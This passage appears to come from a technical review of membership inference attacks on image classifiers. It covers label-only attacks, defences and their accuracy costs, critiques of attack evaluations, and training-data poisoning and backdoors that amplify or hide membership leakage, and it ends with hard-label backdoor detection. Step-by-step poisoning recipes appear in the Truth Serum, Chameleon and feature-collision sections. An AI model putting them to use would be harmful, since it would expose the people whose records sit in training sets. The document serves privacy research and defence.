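None of OSLO's shadow models used the target's architecture, and the attack also worked when the attacker trained them with a different optimisation algorithm. Querying the target with three altered versions of each image instead of one made little difference, because the most heavily altered version nearly always determined the outcome.

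### DHAttack: distance towards a fixed image

The third attack again uses boundary distance. In *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (2025), Li, Li and colleagues proposed measuring it in only one direction. HopSkipJump uses most of its queries to find the shortest path to the boundary. An attacker who only compares the same example's distance on different models doesn't need the shortest path, as long as the direction is the same on every model.

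1. The attacker queries the target with 20,000 images from a similar source and replaces their labels with the ones it returns.
2. The attacker trains 256 shadow models on the relabelled images, which do not include the candidate.
3. The attacker blends the candidate with a completely white image in K equal steps, usually 30, and counts the steps before the predicted label changes. If it never changes, the distance is K.
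4. The attacker measures this distance on every shadow model and fits a Gaussian to the results, with mean μ and standard deviation s.
5. The attacker measures the distance d on the target, which takes up to K queries, and calculates

   score = Φ((d − μ) / s),

   where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attacker predicts "member" if the score is above a threshold.

The score is the estimated share of models trained without the candidate that would have a smaller distance than the target model. This is the offline version of LiRA, with distance in place of confidence.

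For an invented example with five shadow models instead of 256, suppose the hairless cat keeps its label for 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 steps. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.58. On the target it keeps its label for 10 steps, so

score = Φ((10 − 6) / 1.58) = Φ(2.53) = 0.994.

The tabby keeps its label for 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24 steps on the shadow models, with a mean of 21 and a standard deviation of 2.24. On the target it lasts 22 steps, so

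score = Φ((22 − 21) / 2.24) = Φ(0.45) = 0.67.

The tabby is more than twice as far from the boundary as the hairless cat, but only the hairless cat's distance is unusually large for its own photograph. If the distances followed a Gaussian exactly, a threshold of 0.999 would give a false positive rate of 0.1%. The attacker would then miss the hairless cat, because its distance is one step short of the 11 required. Real distances don't follow a Gaussian exactly, especially at the extremes, so Li and colleagues set the threshold by running the attack on a shadow model or on images of random pixels.

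They chose a white image because it is unlike any photograph in the data, so nearly every candidate changes label on the way to it. A black image worked about as well. They also checked every step instead of using bisection, because the label can change more than once along the line.

DHAttack found 2.58% of the members of a ResNet-56 network's CIFAR-10 training set at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, using 50 queries per candidate. Every other label-only attack in the comparison found less than 0.2%, including some that used over 10,000 queries. On VGG-16, DHAttack's AUC was 0.719, slightly below the best competing attack's 0.730, but it found more than four times as many members at an FPR of 0.1%.

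These targets overfitted heavily. The ResNet-56 network had a training accuracy of 98.7% and a test accuracy of 66.2%. Li and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-56 traffic-sign classifier whose training and test accuracy differed by only 7 percentage points. DHAttack found just 0.16% of members there, which was the best result of any attack they tried but close to the 0.1% that guessing would find. It found 0.68% on a different network with a gap of 8 points.

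In this comparison, the data changed along with the gap. Li and colleagues also ran a cleaner test with one type of network and only CIFAR-10. When they increased the training set from 10,000 to 30,000 images, the gap narrowed from 32 to 17 points and DHAttack's TPR fell from 4.0% to 0.96%, though the decline was uneven. For the network trained on 10,000 images, they report a TPR of 2.93% in one experiment and 4.0% in others, so small differences between attacks on this measure may be due to chance.

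### What the query counts leave out

All three attacks greatly reduce the number of queries about the candidate, but they move much of the work elsewhere.

| Attack | Queries per candidate | Queries before the attack | Shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOQO | 1 | None | 16, plus 16 for each candidate |
| YOQO, offline | 1 | None | 16 |
| OSLO | 1 | Some, to choose τ | 6 to 18 |
| DHAttack | Usually 10 to 50 | 20,000 | 256 |

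DHAttack's one-off 20,000 queries are worthwhile only for an attacker with many candidates. If the boundary attack takes 1,000 queries per candidate and DHAttack takes a further 30, DHAttack uses fewer in total when there are at least 21 candidates. For a single patient's record, it uses about 20 times as many. Li and colleagues argue that the 20,000 queries look like normal use of the service because they are ordinary images.

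An attacker can skip some of this work. Without relabelling, DHAttack's TPR against VGG-16 fell only from 1.56% to 1.38%. On ResNet-56, 128 shadow models did as well as 256. But when Li and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with a comparison to a single shadow model, the TPR against VGG-16 dropped to 0.32%, because training is random enough that one model's response to a photograph is a poor guide to how others respond.

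Attackers may find it harder to get enough data than enough computing power. DHAttack worked best when the attacker had about twice as many images as the developer had used for training. With 1,000 images instead of 20,000, its TPR was 0.25%. OSLO's attacker had 25,000 CIFAR images, the same number as the developer. A stranger is unlikely to have 25,000 medical scans from the same hospital. The attacks can still work when the attacker's data differs somewhat from the developer's. With images from another source, DHAttack found 0.86% of VGG-16's members.

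An OSLO attacker also has to choose τ. Peng and colleagues suggest using a small set of known non-members and lowering τ until the target misclassifies enough of the altered images. This is easy for an FPR of 5%, but for 0.1% the attacker would need about 10,000 known non-members to see even ten false alarms.

Other methods make similar trade-offs. Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues note in *XposedMIA* (2026) that an attack called LoMime may use up to a million queries to copy the target model, but needs none after that. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) treats the computation needed to train many shadow models as a major limit on such attacks, especially when the target is large, and proposes a more efficient way to train them.

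### How the attacks fare against defences

Peng and colleagues tested OSLO against six defences on CIFAR-10: MemGuard, L1 and L2 regularisation, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training), adversarial regularisation and differentially private training. MemGuard had no effect, just as it had none on earlier label-only attacks. The other five reduced the attack's success only at strong settings, and those settings also reduced the model's accuracy on new images.

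They also tried adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on deliberately altered images so that small changes no longer fool it. This defence worked only until the attacker trained the shadow models in the same way. Before that, the attack's FPR was above 50%, because the target model resisted changes to members and non-members alike. Afterwards, OSLO found 15.7% of members at an FPR of 0.7%, more than the 7.8% at 0.9% it had found against the undefended model. The defence also lowered test accuracy from 82.6% to 73.8%.

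LDL is a defence designed against label-only attacks. For each query, the service makes many noisy copies, averages the model's probabilities for them, and returns the most likely label. This blurs the boundary the attacker is trying to locate. Under LDL, DHAttack's TPR against VGG-16 fell from 1.56% to 0.54%, probably because the noise can shift its count by only a few steps, and YOQO's accuracy remained high. Differentially private training reduced DHAttack's TPR to 0.20%, but it also cut the model's test accuracy from 75.6% to 58.1%. The ε was 1,523, which gives almost no privacy guarantee.

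### How strong label-only attacks are now

An independent test from October 2026 suggests that per-example comparison can make up for the lack of probabilities. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* compared two attacks on eight small image classifiers, each trained on 2,000 images. The first was modelled on DHAttack and used 256 shadow models. The second was the classic shadow-model attack, which uses full probabilities, with four shadow models.

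The probability attack had the higher AUC in all eight cases, but at an FPR of 1% the label-only attack found more members in six of them. The label-only attack's AUC ranged from 0.51 on handwritten digits to 0.90 on CINIC-10, a harder set of photographs. The CINIC-10 target had a training accuracy of 94% and a test accuracy of 19%, so no developer would release it. On one digit classifier with a test accuracy of 95%, the label-only attack found 2.35% of members at an FPR of 1%.

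Some services make the task easier by returning an explanation with each label, such as the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. Hamdache and colleagues' own attack, from November 2026, gets an estimate of boundary distance directly from this explanation. It takes one query per candidate and no shadow models, and they report success rates of up to 0.95. But it needs about 30 to 100 examples whose membership the attacker already knows, and it is not a true label-only attack because it needs the explanation.

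Precision, calculated here from the published rates, helps show what an attacker could conclude about one person. The table below gives it at an FPR of 0.1%, first with half of the candidates as members and then with one in ten.

| Attack and target | Members found | Precision, half are members | Precision, one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier label-only attack, CIFAR-100 | 0.3% | 75% | 25% |
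| OSLO, CIFAR-100 | 6.7% | 99% | 88% |
| DHAttack, CIFAR-10 | 2.58% | 96% | 74% |
| DHAttack, traffic signs, 7-point gap | 0.16% | 62% | 15% |
| LiRA with probabilities, CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 99% | 92% |
| LiRA, CIFAR-10, well-regularised model | 0.52% | 84% | 37% |

A well-equipped attacker can now use labels alone to identify a few per cent of the members of an overfitted classifier's training set with fair confidence, which was not possible in 2021. There is little evidence that an attacker can confidently identify any members when the model barely overfits.

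The last row shows why the target's quality matters. Jebreel and Sánchez trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with more regularisation and data augmentation, starting from a network trained on other images. Test accuracy rose from 93.6% to 97.0%, while the share of members that LiRA found fell twentyfold. OSLO's CIFAR-10 target reached 82.6% test accuracy, and DHAttack's reached between 66% and 76%.

A real attacker would probably do worse than the table suggests, because researchers usually choose the threshold that gives the desired FPR on the target itself, which requires knowing the target's members. When Jebreel and Sánchez chose LiRA's threshold using only shadow models and aimed for an FPR of 0.001%, the actual rate on regularised CIFAR-10 models averaged 0.033%. With one member in ten candidates, average precision fell from 100% to 91%, and with one in a hundred it fell to 67%.

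### The sceptics and the replies to them

In their critical review, Jebreel and colleagues count an attack as a real threat only if it meets four conditions at once. The target's training accuracy may exceed its test accuracy by at most 10 points, and its test accuracy must be within 5% of the best published result. The attack must have a precision of at least 95% when one candidate in ten is a member, and it must need only a reasonable amount of computation. None of the 13 attacks reviewed met all four conditions. Of the 37 attack-dataset pairs with enough information, only seven used a target that met the first two conditions.

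The review mainly covers attacks that use probabilities, but OSLO and DHAttack would not pass either. If one in ten of the tested points is a member, 95% precision at an FPR of 0.1% requires a TPR of at least 17%, and both attacks are far below that. Both also need several shadow models, and the review rates any attack that trains two or more extra models as high-cost.

Some of these conditions are debatable. The cost rule, for example, does not account for the size of the models. Each of OSLO's 18 models took less than two hours to train on one consumer graphics card, for a total of at most about 34 hours. The attacker can also reuse them for every candidate. This may be too much for a curious neighbour but not for a company or a criminal group. The rule is more convincing when the target is a large model that only a few organisations could afford to imitate.

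The assumption of one member in ten also depends on the situation. It may be too high for an attacker who picks people from the general population. If an insurer had a list of one clinic's former patients, half of them could be members, and OSLO's precision would then be about 99%. An inference that is right 74% of the time can do harm even though it isn't proof, for instance if it leads someone to investigate a person further. Jebreel and Sánchez accept that moderate precision may provide such leads, but stress that it leaves the person room to deny membership.

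Jebreel and colleagues themselves rate LiRA as reliable on four of the five datasets they examined, and RMIA, a newer attack that needs only one to four extra models, as reliable on all five. They object to these attacks largely because researchers tested them on poor models. That alone would show only that better tests were needed. The later experiments with well-regularised models support the sceptics more strongly, because LiRA lost most of its power while the models became more accurate.

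A developer cannot conclude from a TPR of 0.5% that each person faces a small risk. A few people can be seriously exposed even when the average is low, as the experiments with house numbers added to handwritten digits showed.

Identifying those few examples is harder. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated LiRA with newly trained models and found that the set of examples it flagged at an extremely low false-positive rate changed considerably from run to run, but the ranking of examples by likelihood ratio was more stable. A developer looking for vulnerable records should therefore average over several runs and use the ranking, rather than the list from a single attack. Several of the sceptics' objections also don't apply to developers, because they know which examples are members and can train as many models as their budget allows.

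## 2022 to 2025: how poisoning changes what a model leaks

The attacks described so far only query the finished model. Some attackers can also add examples to the training set, for instance by posting images where a developer's web crawler will collect them. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that such an attacker can make other people's examples much easier to detect. In its version of the membership game, the attacker knows the target example before training, adds poisoned points once, and can then only query the model.

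### Mislabelled copies that turn a target into an outlier

The attacker wants the target's presence in the training set to change the model as much as possible. Adding more copies of the target with its correct label would work against this, because the model would then classify the target confidently whether or not the original was in the training set.

This is easiest to see in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by a majority vote among the k most similar training images. Suppose k is 5 and the target is a photograph of a tabby. The attacker adds four exact copies to the training set, two labelled "cat" and two labelled "dog", plus a slightly altered copy labelled "dog".

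- If the original is in the training set, the five nearest images are the original and the four exact copies. Three of them are labelled "cat", so the classifier returns "cat".
- If the original is absent, the five nearest images are all the attacker's. Three of them are labelled "dog", so the classifier returns "dog".

A single hard label then reveals membership with certainty, as long as no other training image is as similar to the tabby as the altered copy. Tramèr and colleagues prove that this works even for points whose removal would not change any prediction without poisoning.

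A deep network has no such exact tie to break, so the attack on deep networks uses a simpler method. The attacker adds several copies of the target photograph to the training set, all with the same wrong label. The model learns to associate the photograph with that label, so the correctly labelled original becomes an outlier, and outliers were already the easiest members to identify.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on 250 random CIFAR-10 images, using the likelihood-ratio attack with 128 models that were also trained on the poison. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 7% of members without poison and 59% with eight mislabelled copies per target. If one candidate in ten is a member, poisoning raises precision from about 89% to 98.5%. On CIFAR-100, poisoning raised the share of members found from 22% to 69%.

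The poison had the greatest effect on images that had been safe. For the 5% of images hardest to attack, four copies raised the TPR from 0.1% to 43%. The TPR for the most exposed 5% was already 73% and changed little. People therefore cannot rely on having an ordinary record to protect them if an attacker targets them. Leakage did not change for images the attacker had not targeted.

Poison also reduced the need for shadow models. With 16 copies per target, the model's confidence fell into a similar range for every target, so a global threshold found 43% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. Without poison, the same threshold did no better than guessing.

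The copies must all carry the same wrong label. When Tramèr and colleagues gave each copy a different wrong label, the attack did worse at low false-positive rates than with no poison. The attacker does not need the exact photograph. Using a similar picture, often of the same kind of object from another angle, reduced the true-positive rate by a factor of less than 1.6.

Attacking 250 images at once lowered test accuracy from 92% to 88%, which a developer might notice. Exact copies with conflicting labels are also easy to search for. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) argues that developers are likely to remove mislabelled points when they curate their data. In its attack, the attacker instead poisons a pre-trained model that the developer later adapts.

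### Why too much poison hides membership from labels

One example in *Truth Serum* is an image of a ship. Without poison, the model's confidence in "ship" was at least 99.98% whether or not it had trained on the image. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training data, confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% for models that had also trained on the original, and between 0% and 2.4% for those that had not. An attacker who can see probabilities can therefore identify many of the models that trained on the original, but one who sees only labels gains nothing, because both groups almost certainly give the ship the wrong label.

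In *Chameleon*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023) confirmed this problem on CIFAR-10. At an FPR of 1%, eight mislabelled copies raised the TPR of the likelihood-ratio attack from 16.2% to 91.4%. The same kind of poison lowered the TPR of a boundary-distance attack from 1.1% to 0%. A misclassified image has a boundary distance of zero, so most members and non-members had become indistinguishable.

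A label-only attacker needs enough poison to make models not trained on the target misclassify it, but not so much that models trained on it also misclassify it. The attacker is trying to push the target's memorisation score towards 1.

Chaudhari and colleagues derive this trade-off for a simplified model. With k mislabelled copies and C classes,

P(correct when trained without the target) = 1 / (e^(k/τ) + C − 1)

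P(correct when trained with the target) = 1 / (e^((k−1)/τ) + 1 + (C − 2)e^(−1/τ)),

where τ measures how random training is. The original cancels one of the copies, which is why k − 1 appears in the second formula. The table applies these formulas to 10 classes with τ set to 0.5. Its last column gives the best TPR that any attacker could achieve from the target's predicted label at an FPR of 5%.

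| Mislabelled copies | Correct if a member | Correct if a non-member | Best TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.1% | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 32.4% | 6.1% | 26.6% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 1.6% | 13.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 6.4% |

The first copy helps because it makes a correct label rarer among non-members. With more copies, correct labels also become so rare among members that the attack can detect few of them. The formulas ignore everything the model learns from other images, so they give an unpoisoned non-member only a one-in-ten chance of the correct label. They are therefore a better guide to why the attack declines than to how many copies a real network needs. In Chaudhari and colleagues' experiments, the TPR also rose and then fell as they added poison.

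An attacker can also poison training data to hide membership. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) does this to make membership tests on language models perform well below chance.

### How Chameleon chooses the number of copies

The number of poisoned copies needed differs from image to image. Models that never trained on a particular photo of a hairless cat may already mislabel it, so it needs no poison, while a photo of a tabby may need several copies. Chameleon, an attack by Chaudhari and colleagues, finds the number for each image by experiment.

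1. The attacker trains eight shadow models on similar data that does not include the target.
2. The attacker averages the confidence that these models give to the target's correct label.
3. If the average is above 15%, the attacker adds one mislabelled copy to the data, trains the models again and repeats the check. The number of copies when the average reaches 15% or less is the number to plant, up to a maximum of six.
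4. The attacker makes random variations of the target, such as flipped or cropped versions, and keeps 64 that shadow models treat much like the target itself. This comparison uses models trained with the target as well as models trained without it.
5. Once the developer has trained on the poisoned data, the attacker queries the target model with these variations and counts the wrong labels. A low count indicates a member.

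The attacker can use probabilities in the first four steps because the shadow models belong to the attacker. Step 3 needs only models trained without the target, because their confidence falls faster as copies accumulate than that of models trained on it, so they start to misclassify the target first.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested the attack on 500 images per dataset. The table compares it with a boundary-distance attack that uses no poison.

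| Data | Average copies per target | Boundary distance, TPR at 1% FPR | Chameleon, TPR at 1% FPR | Chameleon, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 3.5 | 1.1% | 11.4% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4 | 1.3% | 22.8% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.6 | 3.6% | 52.5% | 29.6% |

Each dataset provided 16,000 tests on non-members, so even a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false alarms. On CIFAR-100, targets needed an average of 0.6 copies, so at least 40% of them needed none. Test accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

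The traffic-sign result is the most worrying for developers. The gap attack was only 50.6% accurate, which implies training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by about one percentage point. The boundary-distance attack did little better than guessing, but Chameleon found about a tenth of the members at an FPR of 1% with three or four planted copies per target.

Adapting the number of copies let Chameleon find 22.9% of members on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 1%, compared with 8.1% using the best fixed number. The AUC was 76% in both cases.

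The attack needs little computation, and getting the copies into the training set is the harder requirement. The full attack on CIFAR-10 trained 80 shadow models in under two hours on one consumer graphics card and used them for all 500 targets. A smaller version with 16 models took 21 minutes and still found 15.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

Defences that limit the influence of single examples also work against poison, but with the usual loss of accuracy. Differentially private training at an ε of 100 reduced Chameleon's TPR at an FPR of 1% from 22.6% to 6.1%, but it also reduced the model's test accuracy from 84.3% to 57.6%. Tramèr and colleagues found that a moderate cap on each example's loss made adding two or more mislabelled copies counterproductive for the attacker, because the original could no longer outweigh them. The cap did little against the attack without poison.

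This kind of poison can also mislead a defender who uses memorisation scores to find suspicious points. Suppose the training set contains the victim's correctly labelled photograph of a tabby and three copies labelled "dog", and the model gets the tabby right only because it trained on the original. The original then has a high score, while each copy has a low one because the other two have much the same effect on the model. A defender who deletes the most memorised point would therefore remove the victim's photograph and leave the poison in the training set.

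### Exposing a whole class

Chameleon requires the attacker to know the targets in advance. Tramèr and colleagues also considered an attacker who wants to expose everyone else's data, such as one of two hospitals that pool their records to train a model. In their experiment, the attacker contributed half of the training set and gave all of those images the same label. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate across the other party's images rose from 9% to 16%.

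*Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2022) targets all the members of one class, which falls between these extremes. The attacker has images from the same source as the developer's but does not know which ones the developer used. To expose the cat class, the attacker takes other cat photographs, labels each one at random as something else, and adds them to the training set. General features of cats no longer determine the label, so the model has to learn details of individual photographs and overfits on cats.

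A person checking the labels could find these photographs, so Chen and colleagues designed a version of the attack with correct labels. It targets developers who train only a small classifier on top of a public feature extractor, a pre-trained network that converts each image into a list of features.

1. The attacker picks a cat photograph and a dog photograph.
2. The attacker adjusts the dog photograph until its features are as close as possible to the cat's. No pixel value may change by more than 16 levels out of 255.
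3. The attacker adds the adjusted photograph to the training set with the label "dog".

A person still sees a dog labelled "dog", but the classifier receives the features of a cat with that label. This has the same effect as mislabelling a cat, although the attacker changes no labels.

The table gives the results, averaged over the ten classes, for CIFAR-10 classifiers built on one extractor, Xception. The attacker added 1,000 poisoned images to 10,000 clean ones. The membership test used the model's probabilities with a global threshold.

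| Feature extractor | Poison | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | None | 0.642 | 1.2% | 76.8% |
| Left unchanged | Mislabelled | 0.893 | 3.1% | 73.5% |
| Left unchanged | Correctly labelled | 0.868 | 2.5% | 73.8% |
| Retrained with the classifier | None | 0.573 | 1.1% | 89.8% |
| Retrained with the classifier | Mislabelled | 0.923 | 9.0% | 87.8% |
| Retrained with the classifier | Correctly labelled | 0.581 | 1.3% | 89.8% |

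The correctly labelled poison worked almost as well as the mislabelled kind when the developer left the extractor unchanged. When the developer retrained it, the effect nearly vanished, because the extractor learned to separate the adjusted dogs from the cats. The attack also depends on the attacker having similar data. When the attacker used images from a different dataset, even the mislabelled poison changed the AUC by less than 0.07.

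The rise in AUC is large, but Chen and colleagues give much less evidence that the attacker can confidently identify individual members. They repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a stronger attack that used 128 shadow models for each extractor. Poison again raised the AUC, but with or without it, the TPR at an FPR of 1% stayed below 1%, which is worse than guessing.

They tested no label-only attack. The gap attack should improve too, since the poison makes the model misclassify more new images of the targeted class. Overall accuracy fell by 3.3 percentage points with mislabelled poison and an unchanged extractor. If all of that loss fell on one of ten equally large classes, accuracy in that class would drop by 33 points. Developers can look for such a drop by checking the accuracy of each class. Strong L2 regularisation was another effective precaution and kept the AUC below 0.54 in every test.

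### Backdoors and the membership of clean images

Truth Serum's poison lowers a model's accuracy, whereas a backdoor barely changes its predictions on ordinary images. Goto, Ashizawa and colleagues (2023) asked in *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?* whether an attacker could use backdoors to expose members without noticeably lowering accuracy.

They picked 250 CIFAR-10 images as targets and added 1 to 16 poisoned copies of each to the training set, using either Truth Serum's wrong labels or one of four backdoor methods. They then ran the likelihood-ratio attack on the clean originals. One of the backdoor methods is called LIRA but is unrelated to that attack. Ranges in the table cover the different numbers of copies, and backdoor success is the share of triggered images that receive the adversary's label.

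| Poison | Test accuracy | Backdoor success | AUC on clean targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | – | 0.60 |
| Truth Serum | 85–86% | – | 0.92–0.98 |
| BadNets backdoor | 91% | 94–95% | 0.55–0.57 |
| TaCT backdoor | 91% | 80–82% | 0.50–0.52 |
| LIRA backdoor | 43–68% | 16–70% | 0.49–0.51 |
| IBD backdoor | 71–77% | 12–16% | 0.60–0.64 |

BadNets and TaCT worked as backdoors, but both made the clean targets slightly harder to identify than they were without poison. Goto and colleagues explain this by comparing them with Truth Serum in two ways. Truth Serum separated the model's losses on members from its losses on non-members, but under BadNets and TaCT the two still overlapped. In the neuron activations that each image produced, Truth Serum's targets lay outside the main cluster of training images, while the backdoor targets lay within it.

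The trigger may explain the difference. If a tabby with a yellow square in the corner is labelled "dog", the model can associate that label with the square and still classify the clean tabby as a cat. Truth Serum's copies have no trigger, so their label conflicts directly with the original's.

The evidence from the other two backdoors is weak. Both methods need about as many triggered images as clean ones, but Goto and colleagues used at most 4,000 alongside 25,000 clean images. The resulting models were inaccurate and their backdoors were unreliable. An attack based on loss failed on these models, even though their losses on members and non-members were clearly separated, which should have helped it. Goto and colleagues attribute the failure to the targets' ordinary activations, but say the result might change if the models were more accurate.

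### Testing the backdoored images themselves

A later experiment seems to show the opposite. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) studies federated learning, where several participants train a shared model on their own data and send only model updates to a server. The attacker is a participant who wants to plant a backdoor and needs to know whether the server accepted the poisoned update. The attacker tests how the shared model responds to images containing the backdoor's trigger. If the backdoor seems to be missing, the attacker makes the next update look more ordinary.

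To test whether this could work, they ran a separate experiment with centralised training on handwritten digits. They added a trigger to every training image of the digit 0 and left the labels unchanged. They then trained two shadow models the same way and used them to build a membership classifier. Membership inference on clean digits is close to guessing, but this classifier was more successful on the backdoored ones.

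The experiment probably overstates how much the model reveals about individual images. As McGaughey and colleagues describe it, the members carried the trigger and the non-members did not. The classifier may therefore have detected the trigger's effect on the model's output rather than the effect of training on a particular image. A fairer test would put triggers on both groups and train the model on only one.

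McGaughey and colleagues' result does not conflict with Goto and colleagues' finding, because the two experiments test different images. Goto and colleagues asked whether a backdoor exposes a clean photograph that belongs to someone else, while McGaughey and colleagues asked whether a model's response reveals that triggered images were in its training set. A model can respond strongly to a trigger, such as a yellow square, and still treat clean images as it did before.

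The second result is also compatible with the low memorisation score of each backdoored point, because a model trained on all the triggered digits can differ clearly from one trained on none. *Hide in Plain Sight* (2024) uses this group effect. Data owners plant a correctly labelled backdoor in their own images and can later test whether a model was trained on those images.

Measuring how much clean points leak is therefore unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Any trigger is still in the suspect training images, and detectors based on label stability test those images directly.

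## 2021 to 2026: finding poisoned points from labels

A defender with a poisoned training set wants to identify the poisoned points, delete them and retrain. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) shows theoretically that, under certain assumptions, a developer can get an accurate model without the backdoor if and only if some algorithm can identify the triggered examples. Per-example comparison is one way to try to identify these examples with hard labels.

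### Comparing each training point with models that lacked it

The procedure below adapts DHAttack, which measures an image's distance from the decision boundary by blending the image with white. The procedure checks whether the suspect model keeps predicting a point's training label under more blending than models that never trained on the point.

1. The defender trains comparison models, for example 20, each on a random half of the training set. Every point is then missing from about ten of them.
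2. For each point, the defender counts how many of 30 blending steps leave the suspect model's prediction equal to the training label. If the model already gives the original image a different label, the count is zero.
3. The defender repeats the count on the models that lacked the point and takes the average.
4. The defender subtracts this average from the suspect model's count and ranks the points by the difference, largest first.
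5. Someone inspects the points at the top of the ranking.

DHAttack also divides the difference by the spread of the comparison counts. A point with a flipped label may score zero on every comparison model, making the spread zero, so the plain difference is safer here. Models trained on half the data tend to be weaker, so the defender should compare each difference with the typical difference rather than with zero.

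The number of queries is practical because the defender runs them on their own models. With 50,000 points, 11 models per point and 30 steps, the procedure takes at most 16.5 million queries. HopSkipJump, at 2,500 queries per measurement, would take almost 1.4 billion.

The next table shows what the defender might see. The counts are invented, and the reasoning behind them has yet to be tested. The triggered dog is one of 50 dog photographs with a yellow square in the corner, all labelled "cat".

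| Training point, labelled "cat" | Suspect model | Models without the point | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby (typical) | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| Hairless cat (rare but correct) | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Ordinary dog (flipped label) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Triggered dog, if comparison models saw other triggered dogs | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Triggered dog, if comparison models saw none | 25 | 0 | 25 |

As with memorisation scores, the hairless cat and the mislabelled dog should both rank near the top, but the labels the comparison models give can often distinguish them.

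*Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) corrupted 10% of the training labels, then compared models trained with and without individual points. In networks with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values, leaving out a corrupted point nearly always changed the output for that point a lot. The size of the change varied more in networks without that layer. The paper measured probabilities rather than labels, but its results suggest that a network's design affects how clearly flipped labels stand out.

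No published experiment appears to have tested this procedure, or any other membership inference attack, as a filter for poisoned training data. McGaughey and colleagues came closest with their experiment on backdoored digits, but they did not rank training points or count how many clean ones a filter would remove.

### Why one triggered point looks normal

The fourth row of the table shows the procedure's main failure, which memorisation scores share. A comparison model trained without one triggered dog has still trained on about half of the other 49, so it can label that dog just as the suspect model does.

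*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) gives direct evidence of this problem. The researchers put 20 poisoned points into a CIFAR-10 training set and estimated each training point's influence, meaning how much the model's loss would change without it. Only 2 of the 20 were among the 190 points with the highest estimates. To check whether better estimates would help, they trained 39 models, each without one chosen point, and included all 20 poisoned points among those chosen. For many of the poisoned points, leaving the point out changed the loss hardly more than leaving out a correct one, so measuring the influence of single points more precisely would not have found them.

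Smaller random subsets are impractical. If each comparison model trains on a random fraction f of the data, the chance that its subset contains none of the other 49 triggered dogs is (1 − f)⁴⁹. When f is one half, this chance is about 2 in a quadrillion. To raise it to 50%, the defender would have to train each model on only 1.4% of the data, or about 700 of 50,000 images, and such a model would classify poorly.

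The defender could instead train the comparison models on separate data known to be clean. Those models have never seen the yellow square used as a sign of a cat, so they should label the triggered dog "dog". But if the clean set contains no hairless cats, the procedure will also flag every hairless cat in the training set, even if there are dozens.

Another option is to leave out whole groups of points that may share a source. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes companies that assemble datasets from many outside contributors and sell them to developers. With 100 contributors, the defender could train 100 sets of comparison models, each without one contributor's data. If a single contributor planted all the triggers, one of those sets would be trained without any of them. An adversary with several accounts could defeat this by spreading the triggers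 across the accounts.

Two methods already use the group effect to test whether a model was trained on a data owner's images. In *Membership Inference via Backdooring* (2022), the owner adds a marker to many of their images and later queries a model to see whether it has learned the marker. In *Hide in Plain Sight*, the owner compares the suspect model with a clean one, and makes the trigger stronger in the test images than in the training images, because people who collect data without permission rarely inspect test inputs. Both methods test for the marked images as a group, not for one particular image. The owner's task is easier than the defender's because the owner knows the trigger.

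### Two models-level tests: AEVA and Model X-ray

Some backdoor detectors use hard labels without comparing models trained with and without a point. Two of these, *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) and *Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), test a whole model for the shortcut to one class that a backdoor leaves.

If a yellow square in one corner makes the model label any photograph "cat", then a small change in that corner is enough to move a dog photograph into the cat region. AEVA searches for such changes.

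1. The defender picks a class to test, such as "cat", and collects clean images of every class. The main experiments used 40 per class.
2. For each image from another class, the defender searches for a small change that makes the model label it "cat". The search estimates directions from hard labels in the same way as HopSkipJump, and penalises the total size of the change.
3. The defender records the largest change to any single pixel value. They keep the highest such value for each of the other classes and add these together to get a score for "cat".
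4. The defender repeats this for every class and looks for a class whose score is far from the rest, using

   anomaly index = |score − median score| / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation).

   An index above 4 marks the class as the backdoor's target.

A high score means the change is concentrated in a few pixels, as a small trigger would be. One image is not enough to show this. In a CIFAR-10 model with a 4 by 4 pixel trigger, about 47% of the images gave a peak no higher than the highest peak for an untouched class. If the images behave independently, the chance that all six images in a set fall in this range is 0.47⁶, or about 1%.

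Guo and colleagues tested AEVA on 240 backdoored and 240 clean models for each of three datasets. It flagged only the target class in 91.7% of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and 96.7% on each of the other two datasets. It correctly cleared between 95.4% and 99.2% of the clean models, but on CIFAR-10 it wrongly flagged about one in 22. At the CIFAR-10 rates, if one model in 100 were backdoored, only about 17% of the models AEVA flagged would actually have a backdoor.

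AEVA works less well when the trigger is not a single small patch. On 64 by 64 pixel images, it failed when the trigger was larger than about 14 by 14 pixels. Its accuracy was 81.7% when two triggers led to the same class and 48.3% when three did, although adding up the five largest pixel changes instead of using only the largest helped. It also becomes unreliable if the adversary targets three or more of ten classes, because the targets then no longer stand out from the other classes. Guo and colleagues argue that these attacks would be easier to notice or would make the model less accurate. This argument is more persuasive for a large visible patch than for two or three small ones.

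Model X-ray maps the regions around clean images.

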